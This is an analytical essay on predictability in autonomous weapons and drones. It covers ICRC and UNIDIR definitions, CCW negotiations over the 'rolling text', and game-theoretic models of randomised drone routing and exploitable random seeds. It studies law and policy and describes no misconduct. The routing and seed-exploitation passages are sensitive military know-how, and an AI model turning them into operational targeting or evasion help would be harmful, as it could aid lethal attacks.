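# Outcome predictability and tactical predictability in autonomous military systems

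## What does "predictable" mean for an autonomous military system, and to whom?

An autonomous military system is a machine that, once someone has switched it on, senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses without further human intervention. Some of these systems carry no weapons, such as a drone that maps the inside of a building. Others select and attack targets by themselves, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, defines these as autonomous weapons. Such weapons are not new. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 survey that found 49 of them. This class includes air defences against incoming missiles and rockets, as well as some loitering munitions, which Bode and Watts (2023) describe as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over targets, detect them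 and explode into them. Armed forces have used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine.

A commander who launches an autonomous military system wants it to be predictable, meaning that the commander knows what it will bring about and what it will never do. The enemy also wants it to be predictable, because anyone who can foresee a drone's next turn can hide from it or shoot it down. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a tension between the need for weapons to predictably do the right thing and the need for them to respond flexibly to conditions nobody predicted. It also lists "dangerous predictability" among the faults designers should avoid.

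Outcome predictability is how well those responsible for a system can foresee its effects and the limits it will stay within. Tactical predictability is how well an observer, especially an enemy, can foresee the system's individual moves. "Tactical" is a working label, not an established term.

### A drone, a box and sixty minutes

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a 10 km by 10 km area for up to 60 minutes. The drone may attack only mobile air-defence radars, and at most once. These limits on area, time, target type and number of attacks make up the drone's envelope.

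The envelope does not specify what the drone does from minute to minute. That depends on its policy, the rule that maps what the drone observes to what it does next. A very simple policy might be to fly along the current strip of ground, turn towards any radar signal of the listed type, and leave when the hour is nearly over. A policy can include chance, as when software picks the next strip at random. It can also be learned from data instead of written by a programmer. The trajectory is the whole sequence of positions, turns and attacks that results on a particular day.

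Autonomy is the range of choices that the envelope leaves to the policy. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) defines it as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and distinguishes it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. Autonomy comes in degrees and doesn't require sophisticated software. The ICRC points out that a weapon with a very simple design can still be highly autonomous in its targeting.

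The envelope can leave the drone millions of possible routes. Suppose the box is divided into ten parallel lanes, each 10 km long and 1 km wide, and the drone's sensor covers a lane in one pass. Flying all ten lanes takes 100 km. If the drone always moves along the edge of the box from the end of one lane to the nearest end of the next, the longest route adds 49 km of sideways travel, for a total of 149 km. At 160 km/h that takes just under 56 minutes, which leaves about four for the turns. So every possible order of lanes fits the envelope, and there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 of them. Provided that the drone works and finds nothing to attack, the commander can count on a complete search within the hour without knowing the order in which the drone will search the lanes.

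Many trajectories can lead to the same result. Let τ be the trajectory and f(τ) the feature of it that the commander cares about, here "whole box searched, nothing outside it touched, finished on time". f(τ) has the same value for all 3,628,800 orders, so someone can be sure of f(τ) while being very unsure of τ. The reverse is impossible, because anyone who knows the whole trajectory can work out every result that depends on it alone.

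Navies already write envelopes of this sort. Feldman and colleagues describe how this works on ships with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares a set of behaviour "packages", which fix the parameters for the system's semi-automated and fully automated modes. The captain can then activate a package. By that point the crew has done much of its predicting, about a range of situations rather than any particular missile.

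### Technical, operational and outcome predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), by Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), contains the closest published scheme. It divides predictability into technical, operational and outcome predictability. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, says it was undertaken because diplomats had debated predictable weapons for years amid "significant ambiguity" about what "predictable" meant.

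Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or on its training data. If the search drone recognised 95 radars out of 100 in desert trials but only 60 out of 100 over wet forest, its technical predictability is poor. A drone that recognised 60 in both places would be more predictable, even though it performed worse in the desert. War makes this match hard to achieve. In a later UNIDIR study on data problems in military systems, Holland Michel warned that conflict makes it hard to collect data like those a system was developed on, and that some of the resulting failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

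Operational predictability concerns a system's individual actions. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone sent into a cave. Its operators don't know where the passages fork or where rubble blocks the way, so they cannot know which turns the drone will take, even if every part of it works perfectly. Holland Michel therefore treats operational unpredictability as unavoidable in autonomous systems, and as a feature, because people use autonomy where they cannot specify the moves beforehand.

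Outcome predictability concerns the effects of using the system. The cave drone's operators may be quite confident that they will get a map back and that nobody will be harmed, even if they can't predict any of the turns the drone will take. In the terms set out above, outcome predictability keeps its name, but operational predictability is called tactical predictability to emphasize who is watching the system.

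"Unavoidable" is a little too strong, because a drone that flies a fixed pattern over empty ground has nothing to react to and makes no surprising moves. The claim holds when a system's moves depend partly on its surroundings and the operator doesn't know those surroundings, which is probably the case in most uses where anyone would want autonomy.

The operators cannot foresee the drone's turns because they don't know the cave, but on a battlefield, the enemy may have lived in it for a year. If the enemy also learns that the drone always takes the left-hand passage, they can predict its route better than the operators can. Being unpredictable to its operators therefore doesn't in itself protect the drone. Its moves are unpredictable to the enemy only if they depend on something the enemy doesn't know, such as the details of the policy or the result of a random draw.

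Campaigners against these weapons sometimes conflate outcome predictability with tactical predictability. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page on a campaign site, calls the weapons "unpredictable by design" because their makers program them to stay one step ahead of enemy systems, and counts this as a danger. This looks wrong as a description of the whole category, since the ICRC reported in 2019 that existing autonomous weapons generally ran simple, rule-based software. Designers can build weapons of the kind the campaigners describe, but the danger to bystanders depends on outcome predictability, which a random choice among ten lanes doesn't affect.

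The ICRC instead distinguishes between predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome that will result. An anti-personnel landmine is very predictable in the narrow sense, because it explodes when anything over a certain weight presses on it, but highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC says the same of loitering weapons that home in on radars. The user knows exactly what triggers them, but not which radar they will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

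The search drone has the same property, which makes it hard to separate outcomes neatly from moves. Its attack is both the drone's next move for the radar crew and the mission's most important effect for the commander. The envelope limits the drone to at most one attack, on a listed type of radar, within a known area of 100 square kilometres and a known hour. The ICRC accepts that limits on task, area, time and environment make consequences more predictable, but doubts that they are enough in any but the simplest surroundings. Part of that dispute is about law and how specific a commander's foresight has to be. The rest is about what the area contains, since a stretch of open desert and an area with a town in it can have identical envelopes but very different outcome predictability.

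### Reliability and understandability

Reliability is a measure of how often a system fails. It is different from predictability, though people often treat the two as the same. The landmine can go off every time it is triggered and still be unpredictable in its effects. A system can also be unreliable but predictable. If the search drone's engine cuts out on one flight in five, a commander can plan around that by sending two drones. There is then a 96 per cent chance that at least one completes the search, if the failures are independent.

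The assumption that drones fail independently is weak when software does the recognising. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. If some type of farm machinery looks like a radar vehicle to one drone, it will look like one to a second drone with the same software, so the second drone adds no safety. Feldman and colleagues similarly criticise forces that rely on one "best" model, which they call a predictable single point of failure.

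A system can be unpredictable even when it makes no error. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, and they apply the definition to correct results as well as mistakes. An outcome may be formally correct but unwanted and impossible to foresee at deployment. For example, the search drone might find a genuine enemy radar of the listed type parked in a school courtyard.

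*Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* (2020), UNIDIR's summary of a diplomatic side event that year, includes two demands: autonomous systems in combat should do what their operators expect, and they should do it for intelligible reasons. A system can be predictable without being understandable, and vice versa. People understand how a landmine works but can't predict who will set it off. A crew that has flown with a drone for months may know very well how it behaves near power lines without being able to explain why. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that knowing how a system behaves matters far more to the soldiers who rely on it than explanations, which mainly help the engineers who design and repair it. That seems right for familiar conditions. In unfamiliar ones, the crew can no longer rely on experience, and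 with an explanation they might have known this in advance.

### Who is predicting, and in how much detail

Unlike its weight, a system's predictability therefore depends on more than the system itself. Spazian and colleagues, summarising Holland Michel's study, say that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, since it depends on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system. An observer here means anyone who tries to foresee what the system will do, together with what that person knows.

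The lanes make this concrete. Suppose software draws their order at random, with every order equally likely. Before take-off, an enemy who knows this faces 3,628,800 possibilities. After watching the drone fly three lanes the enemy faces 5,040, and after eight lanes only two. A technician who has read the order off the drone's memory faces one possibility throughout. Nothing about the drone differs between these cases. (Entropy, a measure in bits, puts such uncertainty on a common scale.)

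General knowledge of the technology does little to help an observer predict a system whose policy comes from training. An article on legal liability from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argues that a person can't foresee what a learning machine will do without also knowing what it has learned. The maker may know this when the commander does not.

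Whether a system is predictable also depends on what is being predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as the extent to which someone can anticipate chosen indicators, at levels of detail from one user's query to the direction of the whole field, and adds that full predictability isn't always necessary or practical. An observer may be nearly certain that the search drone will stay in the box, but have only a rough probability that it will be in the north-east corner at minute 20. Wallach's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016) treats all predictability as a matter of degree, which could in theory be expressed as a probability, and holds that it applies only within the task limits for which the designers built the system. A claim that a weapon is "predictable" is therefore incomplete unless it says to whom and about what.

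### Command by intent

Armies have long depended on people whose moves nobody at headquarters can foresee. The Prussian army made this a doctrine in the nineteenth century, and many Western forces now teach it as mission command, or command by intent. A superior sets the aim and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the moves. For example, a colonel might order a captain to keep a bridge out of enemy hands until dawn, but forbid crossing the river or shelling the village. The colonel doesn't know where the captain will put the machine guns and would gain little by dictating it, since the captain can see the ground. Ideally, the enemy doesn't know either. This combination of high outcome predictability and low tactical predictability is fairly ordinary for human soldiers.

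The drone's order has the same form, but the two cases are less alike than they look. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that machines cannot properly be said to "decide" or "choose", whether in philosophy, ethics, law or engineering. Even if that question is left open, there is a practical difference, because the captain accepts the order and answers for what follows. States discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have agreed, in guiding principles that Spazian and colleagues quote, that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", so all of it stays with the people around the drone, including responsibility for moves that none of them picked.

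The colonel has been a captain and has trained with this one, and so can also predict the captain's actions by asking what a sensible officer would do at that bridge. This method works badly for machines. The ICRC warned in 2019 that image-recognition software makes mistakes that a human never would, because it has no grasp of meaning or context. That explanation fits large language models, the technology behind chatbots, less well, because they can take in a written order and a good deal of its context. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of such models in military decision-making, nevertheless reports that their behaviour is hard to predict even when they function as designed, though it holds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

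Orders also have limits that nobody states. The colonel doesn't tell the captain to spare the ambulance on the bridge, or to send word if the war ends at midnight. The captain knows the purpose of the order and can see when obeying it literally would defeat that purpose. The search drone has only its four limits and its policy. If neither covers the radar in the school courtyard, the commander cannot count on the drone to hold its fire.

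## What must a commander be able to foresee?

Outcome predictability consists of five things a commander should know before the search drone takes off. The first four are what the drone may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The commander knows these from the envelope, provided the drone keeps to it. The fifth is the chance of error, which no order can determine. This is the chance that the drone will break one of its limits, hit something that isn't a mobile air-defence radar, or hit a real radar with bystanders next to it.

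None of them requires the commander to foresee individual moves, because a limit covers every trajectory inside it at once. The drone may attack in the fourth minute or the fifty-eighth, but it cannot attack the wrong thing twice. (Making a machine keep to its limits is a separate engineering problem.)

The chance of error is harder to foresee because it seems to depend on the route. Suppose the box contains one genuine radar, which the drone always recognises, and 2,000 civilian vehicles. The drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking each vehicle for a radar, and it attacks the first object it identifies as one. If the genuine radar comes first on the route, the drone is certain to attack it. If the radar comes last, the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle instead is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.

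So the route greatly affects the outcome. But the commander doesn't know where the radar is, which is why the drone is searching. If the radar is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, the chance of a wrong attack is about 57 per cent, whichever lane order the software has drawn. Telling the commander the order wouldn't improve this forecast. It would help only a commander who already had a good idea of where the radar was and might want to choose which lane the drone searches first.

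### The same limits at sea and in a town

No reasonable commander would launch a drone with a 57 per cent risk of hitting a civilian vehicle, but the same drone might be acceptable elsewhere. Suppose the box lies over open sea, where the enemy keeps its radar on a barge and the only other objects are two fishing boats. The drone has the same envelope and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking any given object for a radar.

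| | Open sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the drone could mistake for a radar | 2 | 2,000 |
| Chance of a wrong attack if the radar is there | 0.1% | 57% |
| Chance of a wrong attack if the radar has left | 0.2% | 86% |
| Average number of bystanders within 20 m of a strike | about 0 | about 6 |

The last row applies even when the drone hits the right target. A circle with a radius of 20 m covers about 1,260 square metres. In a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, spread evenly, that circle would contain about six people.

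These numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that the drone's mistakes are independent, although the same software tends to repeat its mistakes. If the drone misidentifies vans with satellite dishes on their roofs, the risk is small in a town with no such vans and very large in one with a television station. The commander therefore has to know what kinds of objects are in the area as well as how many.

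Outcome predictability therefore depends on the machine, the task and the surroundings together. An engineer can try to measure how often the drone mistakes a van for a radar (statistical testing has its own difficulties), but can't say how many vans will be in the search area on a given day. That estimate has to come from someone who knows the area, and their knowledge goes out of date while the drone is flying.

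A commander can foresee the legal status of some targets more easily than that of others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. While it carries soldiers, lawyers call the bus a military objective by use. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and are much less likely to have become civilian objects by the time of the strike. An order to attack "air-defence radars" therefore stays accurate for longer than an order to attack "vehicles carrying soldiers", even if the drone recognises both perfectly.

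### Brimstone

The British Brimstone missile, which entered service with the Royal Air Force in 2005, shows how this works in practice. Its designers built it to destroy columns of armoured vehicles. In its original mode, the aircraft's crew could fire it without choosing a particular vehicle, and a radar in its nose would search for something with the radar signature of a tank or similar target. The crew could program the missile to accept targets only inside a set area and to destroy itself if it found none there. It has one warhead and a short flight.

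So the crew knew the area, the approximate time, the type of target and the maximum number of attacks, but not which tank the missile would hit. They had little need to know this when attacking an armoured column in open country, the kind of attack Brimstone was designed for. Afghanistan had few enemy tanks and many civilians. British rules of engagement there required a person to control the attack, so the air force could not use Brimstone in this mode. In 2008 it began adding a laser seeker to existing missiles so that the crew could guide them to a target of their choice.

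### The limits in the UN draft

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Their group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft called the "rolling text". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised it between rounds of talks.

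GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, comes close to defining outcome predictability. Under paragraph 7B, states should ensure that the effects of these weapons "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". The means include the same four limits set for the search drone: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. Paragraph 7C adds that the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. If the drone could extend its own search area, a commander could not use the original limits to predict where it might operate.

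The draft also prohibits using such weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of use. Because the test depends on the circumstances, the same drone could be lawful over the sea and prohibited over a town. Neither provision requires anyone to foresee a weapon's route or the order of its actions.

Paragraph 7B contains no figures, and the ICRC's delegate points out in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the automatic transcripts of the group's final session, that the measures set no maximum area or time. Leaving out these limits is defensible because any single figure would be too strict at sea or too loose in a town.

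By that session, the chair had proposed dropping the number of engagements from the list. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored as concrete guidance. Norway argued that a cap on engagements, after which someone has to authorise more, is a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with what the commander intended. Israel wanted to present the whole list as examples of tools that states may use where appropriate.

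Norway seems right about the cap on attacks, because limits on area and time don't set a maximum number. If the radar has left the town and the drone carries plenty of munitions, the drone will attack two civilian vehicles on average (2,000 × 0.001), and could attack five or six. With a cap of one attack, the commander knows it will attack at most one.

### The dispute over the word "predictable"

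An earlier version of the rolling text would have had states ensure that effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. The December version omitted this. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for the paragraph to be restored, arguing that these characteristics are essential to meaningful human control over the use of force. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair described the changes to that part of the text as streamlining to avoid duplication.

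The chair had a point about predictability, since effects that a commander can adequately anticipate are more or less the same as adequately predictable effects. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security made this argument on 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript. They held that predictability is implicit in existing law, because nobody can take precautions or weigh harm to civilians against military advantage without foreseeing an attack's effects. They preferred to write the substance of the four terms into the relevant paragraphs, because the meaning of the terms themselves was uncertain. They thought traceability had the least coverage elsewhere, and suggested that states keep operational logs to reconstruct what a weapon had done.

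The four terms came back anyway in the draft report of July 2026. The chair then proposed removing "adequately", which some delegations found ambiguous, and requiring predictable effects as well as predictable operation. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September, Russia still didn't understand what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, and would have trouble accepting them without definitions. Pakistan replied, in effect, that the rest of the text made no sense without them. The draft relied on people judging whether an attack's anticipated effects would be lawful, and they could do this only if they could anticipate the system's behaviour.

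Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom took a middle position and could accept "predictable" with a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The UK added that the terms had no distinct legal meaning, although they are common among engineers and in policy documents. Singapore had argued the day before that the legal standard is based on the effects expected in advance and doesn't require perfect prediction.

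There is a strong case for qualifying "predictable" with a word such as "adequately". Even the drone over the empty sea has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a fishing boat, and if "predictable" allowed no uncertainty, no weapon would qualify, not even a rifle. "Adequately" leaves open how much uncertainty is acceptable, but Australia proposed that a system must be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. For the search drone, the commander would have to know enough about the box to decide whether the attack would be lawful.

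An unqualified requirement also calls for care because "operation" could mean several things. If it includes the weapon's route, a drone that picks its lanes at random would fail, even though the random choice doesn't affect what it may attack. The ICRC's paper avoids this problem in its account of the July draft, which describes a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. A designer could meet that requirement and still make the route as irregular as the mission allows.

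The chair's revised draft of 3 September kept a paragraph on the four terms and explained what they required in this context. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. In den Bosch later presented the report to the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference. He said its risk-mitigation measures were based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer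 robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The Red Cross and the United States

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In its August 2026 paper, it urged states to keep the draft's prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It regards this prohibition as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

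The ICRC's delegate told the September session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. This position is compatible with a weapon whose moves nobody can foresee.

The ICRC also wants two restrictions that the draft lacked. Autonomous weapons should attack only military objectives by nature, and they should never target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The difficulty is the same as with the bus, but worse, because a soldier can become a protected person in the second it takes to raise both hands, so a forecast that was correct at launch may be wrong almost immediately.

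The United States has resisted a new prohibition. Its delegate said the draft's wording on unanticipated effects was unclear, duplicated another paragraph, and addressed a matter that existing prohibitions already covered. The US was willing to work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must complete their engagements within a time frame, an area and other operational constraints that match what the commander and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

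The directive and the ICRC's position therefore agree on most of what a commander must foresee. Both rely on limits and do not require the commander to predict individual moves. They disagree about whether any class of target should be off limits from the start. The directive leaves that to the law of war and to review by senior officials, while the ICRC doubts that case-by-case judgement will protect people well enough.

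### How long a forecast has to last

States at the September talks also disagreed about when the commander must foresee the outcome. Norway thought one proposed wording implied that a judgement before the weapon's activation would always be enough. It objected that the duty of constant care under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, and it wanted them to remain able to act on a new judgement during the operation. Singapore thought wording to that effect would be impossible to apply in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that it wasn't asking for constant control, only for the ability to act on a judgement whenever the law requires one.

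Both delegations have a reasonable point, and mission length probably explains much of the difference between them. An interceptor may fly for only ten seconds, during which its surroundings are unlikely to change much. The search drone flies for an hour. If a convoy of refugees enters the search area in the fortieth minute, the commander's forecast no longer holds. The commander then needs a way to recall the drone, or should have sent it out for a shorter time.

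## What does an enemy gain by foreseeing the next move?

Knowing a drone's next move is more useful to an enemy who must choose between two places for its only gun than to the drone's commander, who can usually manage without knowing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, can quantify how much that knowledge is worth to the enemy.

Suppose a drone must get past a ridge and can fly round it to the north or the south. The enemy has one air-defence gun and must place it on one route before learning which route the drone will take. The table gives the drone's chance of survival. A gun in the south does less damage because the valley there is wider.

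| | Gun in the north | Gun in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone flies north | 0.2 | 1 |
| Drone flies south | 1 | 0.6 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning whatever one side gains, the other loses. The commander wants to maximize the drone's chance of survival, and the enemy wants to minimize it.

### Finding the best odds

An enemy who notices that the drone always flies south will keep the gun there. That is the enemy's best response, the choice that does best against what the other side is doing. The drone still has a 0.6 chance with the gun in the south, which makes always flying south look sensible, but the commander's best response is now to switch to the north. The enemy then moves the gun north, the commander switches back to the south, and the cycle repeats without end.

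*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same thing can happen between a defender who places sensors and an attacker who picks routes, when neither sees the other's choice beforehand. In the paper's example, two routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. Wherever the defender puts the sensor, the attacker does best on the other route, and the defender would then do better to move the sensor there.

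The commander can escape this cycle with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that the drone flies north. If the gun is in the north, the drone's chance of survival is 0.2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p. If the gun is in the south, it is 1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p. Raising p lowers the first chance and raises the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. They are equal at p = 1/3, which gives the drone about a 0.73 chance of survival wherever the enemy puts the gun.

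The enemy also has a best mixture, putting the gun in the north one time in three. This holds the drone's chance to 0.73 whichever way it flies, so no policy can guarantee the commander more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices has a value of this kind, which each side can secure without knowing what the other will do.

How often the drone should take each route depends on how dangerous the gun is there. Meeting the gun lowers the drone's chance of survival by 0.8 in the north and 0.4 in the south, so the drone should fly north half as often as south. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, apply the same principle to a convoy crossing a network of possible paths. For each ambush site, they multiply the chance that the convoy passes through by the losses it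 would suffer in an ambush there. They then choose the route probabilities that make the largest of these products as small as possible. In one test, the ambusher's reach divided the terrain into seven equally dangerous strips, and the best policy made the convoy equally likely to pass through each.

Extra routes help even if they are dangerous. If the drone had a third route as dangerous as the northern one, it could fly south half the time and take each of the other two routes a quarter of the time. Its guaranteed chance of survival would rise from 0.73 to 0.8 if the enemy still had only one gun.

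### A known survival rate and an unknown route

A policy's exploitability is how far its result falls below the best result any policy can guarantee when the opponent knows the policy but not the next random draw. Always flying south has an exploitability of about 0.13, because an enemy who knows the habit can reduce the drone's chance of surviving from 0.73 to 0.6. Over a hundred flights, the commander would lose about 13 more drones because of the habit. The one-third mixture has an exploitability of zero.

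In this game, the mixture also makes the drone's survival rate easier for the commander to predict. The drone survives 73 per cent of the time wherever the gun is, so the commander doesn't have to guess what the enemy will do. Yet nobody, including the commander, knows the route until the software makes the draw. If the drone always flew south, everyone would know its route, but its survival rate could be anything from 60 to 100 per cent, depending on what the enemy did.

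The disadvantage of the mixture is that the commander can't exploit a careless enemy. If the gun has stood in the north for weeks, flying south is safe until someone moves it. Haywood (1954) described a similar choice in US military doctrine, which told commanders to plan around what an enemy could do instead of what they thought it intended. Haywood argued that game theory lets a commander analyse the risk of departing from that rule. In this example, flying south beats the mixture if the chance that the gun is in the north is more than one in three. Compared with the mixture, it raises the chance of survival by 0.27 if the gun is in the north and lowers it by 0.13 if the gun is in the south.

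### The most random policy is not the best one

Tossing a fair coin would guarantee the drone only a 0.6 chance of survival, the same as always flying south, which requires no randomness. The drone would fly north half the time, which is too often. With the gun in the north, its chance of survival would be the average of 0.2 and 1, or 0.6.

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about which action will occur. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard definition, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum is over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. The one-third mixture has an entropy of about 0.92 bits.

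| Policy | Entropy (bits) | Survival if the enemy knows the policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Always south | 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| North one time in three | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0 |

The best policy is therefore easier to predict than a coin flip. An enemy who always guesses "south" will be right two times out of three, but only on the route where the gun does the least harm.

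Savas and colleagues also count how many yes-or-no questions an observer needs, on average, to identify each move. Their observer knows the probabilities and asks about the most likely option first. With two routes, the observer needs one question whether or not the odds are even, so the count is the same for the coin and the one-third mixture. With the three routes described above, the observer first asks whether the drone is going south. Half the time the answer is yes, and otherwise the observer needs one more question, so the average is 1.5. The entropy is also 1.5 bits.

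Both measures suit an observer who wants to identify the whole path. For the search drone that covers ten lanes in random order, the entropy is about 21.8 bits before take-off and 12.3 bits after it has flown three lanes. But an enemy doesn't always need the whole path. If a drone chooses among millions of routes that all cross the same bridge, the entropy is very high, but the enemy only has to guard the bridge. An enemy with one gun also gets only one guess, while the observer who asks questions can keep asking until the path is certain.

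Neither measure accounts for how much a correct guess by the enemy harms the drone. The most random choice of route is also the best one if the enemy has one gun, the routes never meet, and the gun would do the same damage on each. Otherwise, maximising entropy may produce a worse policy. Boidot and colleagues report the entropy of their convoy routes, but they choose the routes by minimising losses. Entropy is still useful when nobody can estimate those losses, and engineers can maximise it while guaranteeing that a system completes its task.

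### Hiding the draw instead of the policy

Knowing that the drone flies north one time in three doesn't help the enemy, because the gun does equally well in either place. But an enemy who learns that the drone will fly north today can shoot it down four times out of five. The commander therefore has to protect each randomly chosen route much more carefully than the odds used to choose it.

*The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), an introduction to game theory from the US research institute RAND, gives the same advice. A player must keep the next choice secret, but can let the opponent know the odds and every past choice. If a chance device makes the decision, the next move is "just as obscure to you as it is to him", so a spy cannot find it out in advance.

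Policies are hard to hide, because the enemy can capture a drone and read its software, or just watch it fly. After a hundred flights, an observer could typically estimate the one-third probability to within about ten percentage points. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) therefore assumes an attacker who knows a patrol's strategy and watches its movements, but cannot predict its random choices.

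Publishing the policy, or at least sharing it widely, is also useful because testers, lawyers and senior officers have to examine it before they can judge what the drone might do. If the drone's survival depended on keeping the policy secret, each of these people would be a risk to it. Similarly, cryptographers have long designed ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key.

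Keeping a policy secret can still help if the policy is a poor one. For example, always flying south works well until the enemy notices, but the commander may not know when that has happened. An enemy who captures a copy of a learned policy can also train an opposing policy against it.

### Weak random numbers

A random draw is only as unpredictable as its source. Computers usually make random numbers by using a fixed rule to stretch a short random input, called a seed, into a long sequence. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can reproduce the sequence.

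In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they don't. Perfect play takes one random bit per round. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, prove that if a player has a random seed of only (1 − γ)n bits for n rounds, the opponent can win at least γ points per round on average. The opponent lists every sequence of moves the seed could produce, crosses off those that don't fit the moves so far, and plays against the next move that appears in most of the remaining sequences.

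A 10-bit seed can produce only 1,024 sequences, so over 100 rounds the opponent can win at least 90 points. The drone would have the same problem. Each flight reveals about 0.92 bits, so an enemy with a copy of the software could typically work out a 10-bit seed after about a dozen flights and would then know every later route.

Some bad designs produce seeds that are nearly as easy to guess as a 10-bit seed, which no competent engineer would choose. If the software takes its seed from the clock at launch, in milliseconds, an enemy who knows the launch time to within a minute has only 60,000 seeds to try, equivalent to about 16 bits.

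The usual remedy is a cryptographic generator with a long, secret and truly random seed. Its output isn't truly random, but an opponent with realistic computing power can't tell the difference. Budinich and Fortnow show that players limited to practical amounts of computation can use far fewer random bits this way and still come very close to perfect play. This works if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist.

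### If the enemy sees the move in time

Even a perfect random source doesn't help if the enemy can see which way the drone has turned and still move the gun. The drone's chance of survival is then 0.2 if it flies north and 0.6 if it flies south. Flying north one-third of the time gives an average of 0.47, and a fair coin gives 0.4, so the best policy is to fly south every time, for a chance of 0.6.

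Lin and colleagues prove more generally that randomising can't do better than the best fixed choice if the other side sees the actual draw before responding. In the drone example, the enemy gains 0.13 by foreseeing the move if the commander knows about the leak and switches to flying south, and 0.27 if the commander doesn't know and keeps using the mixture.

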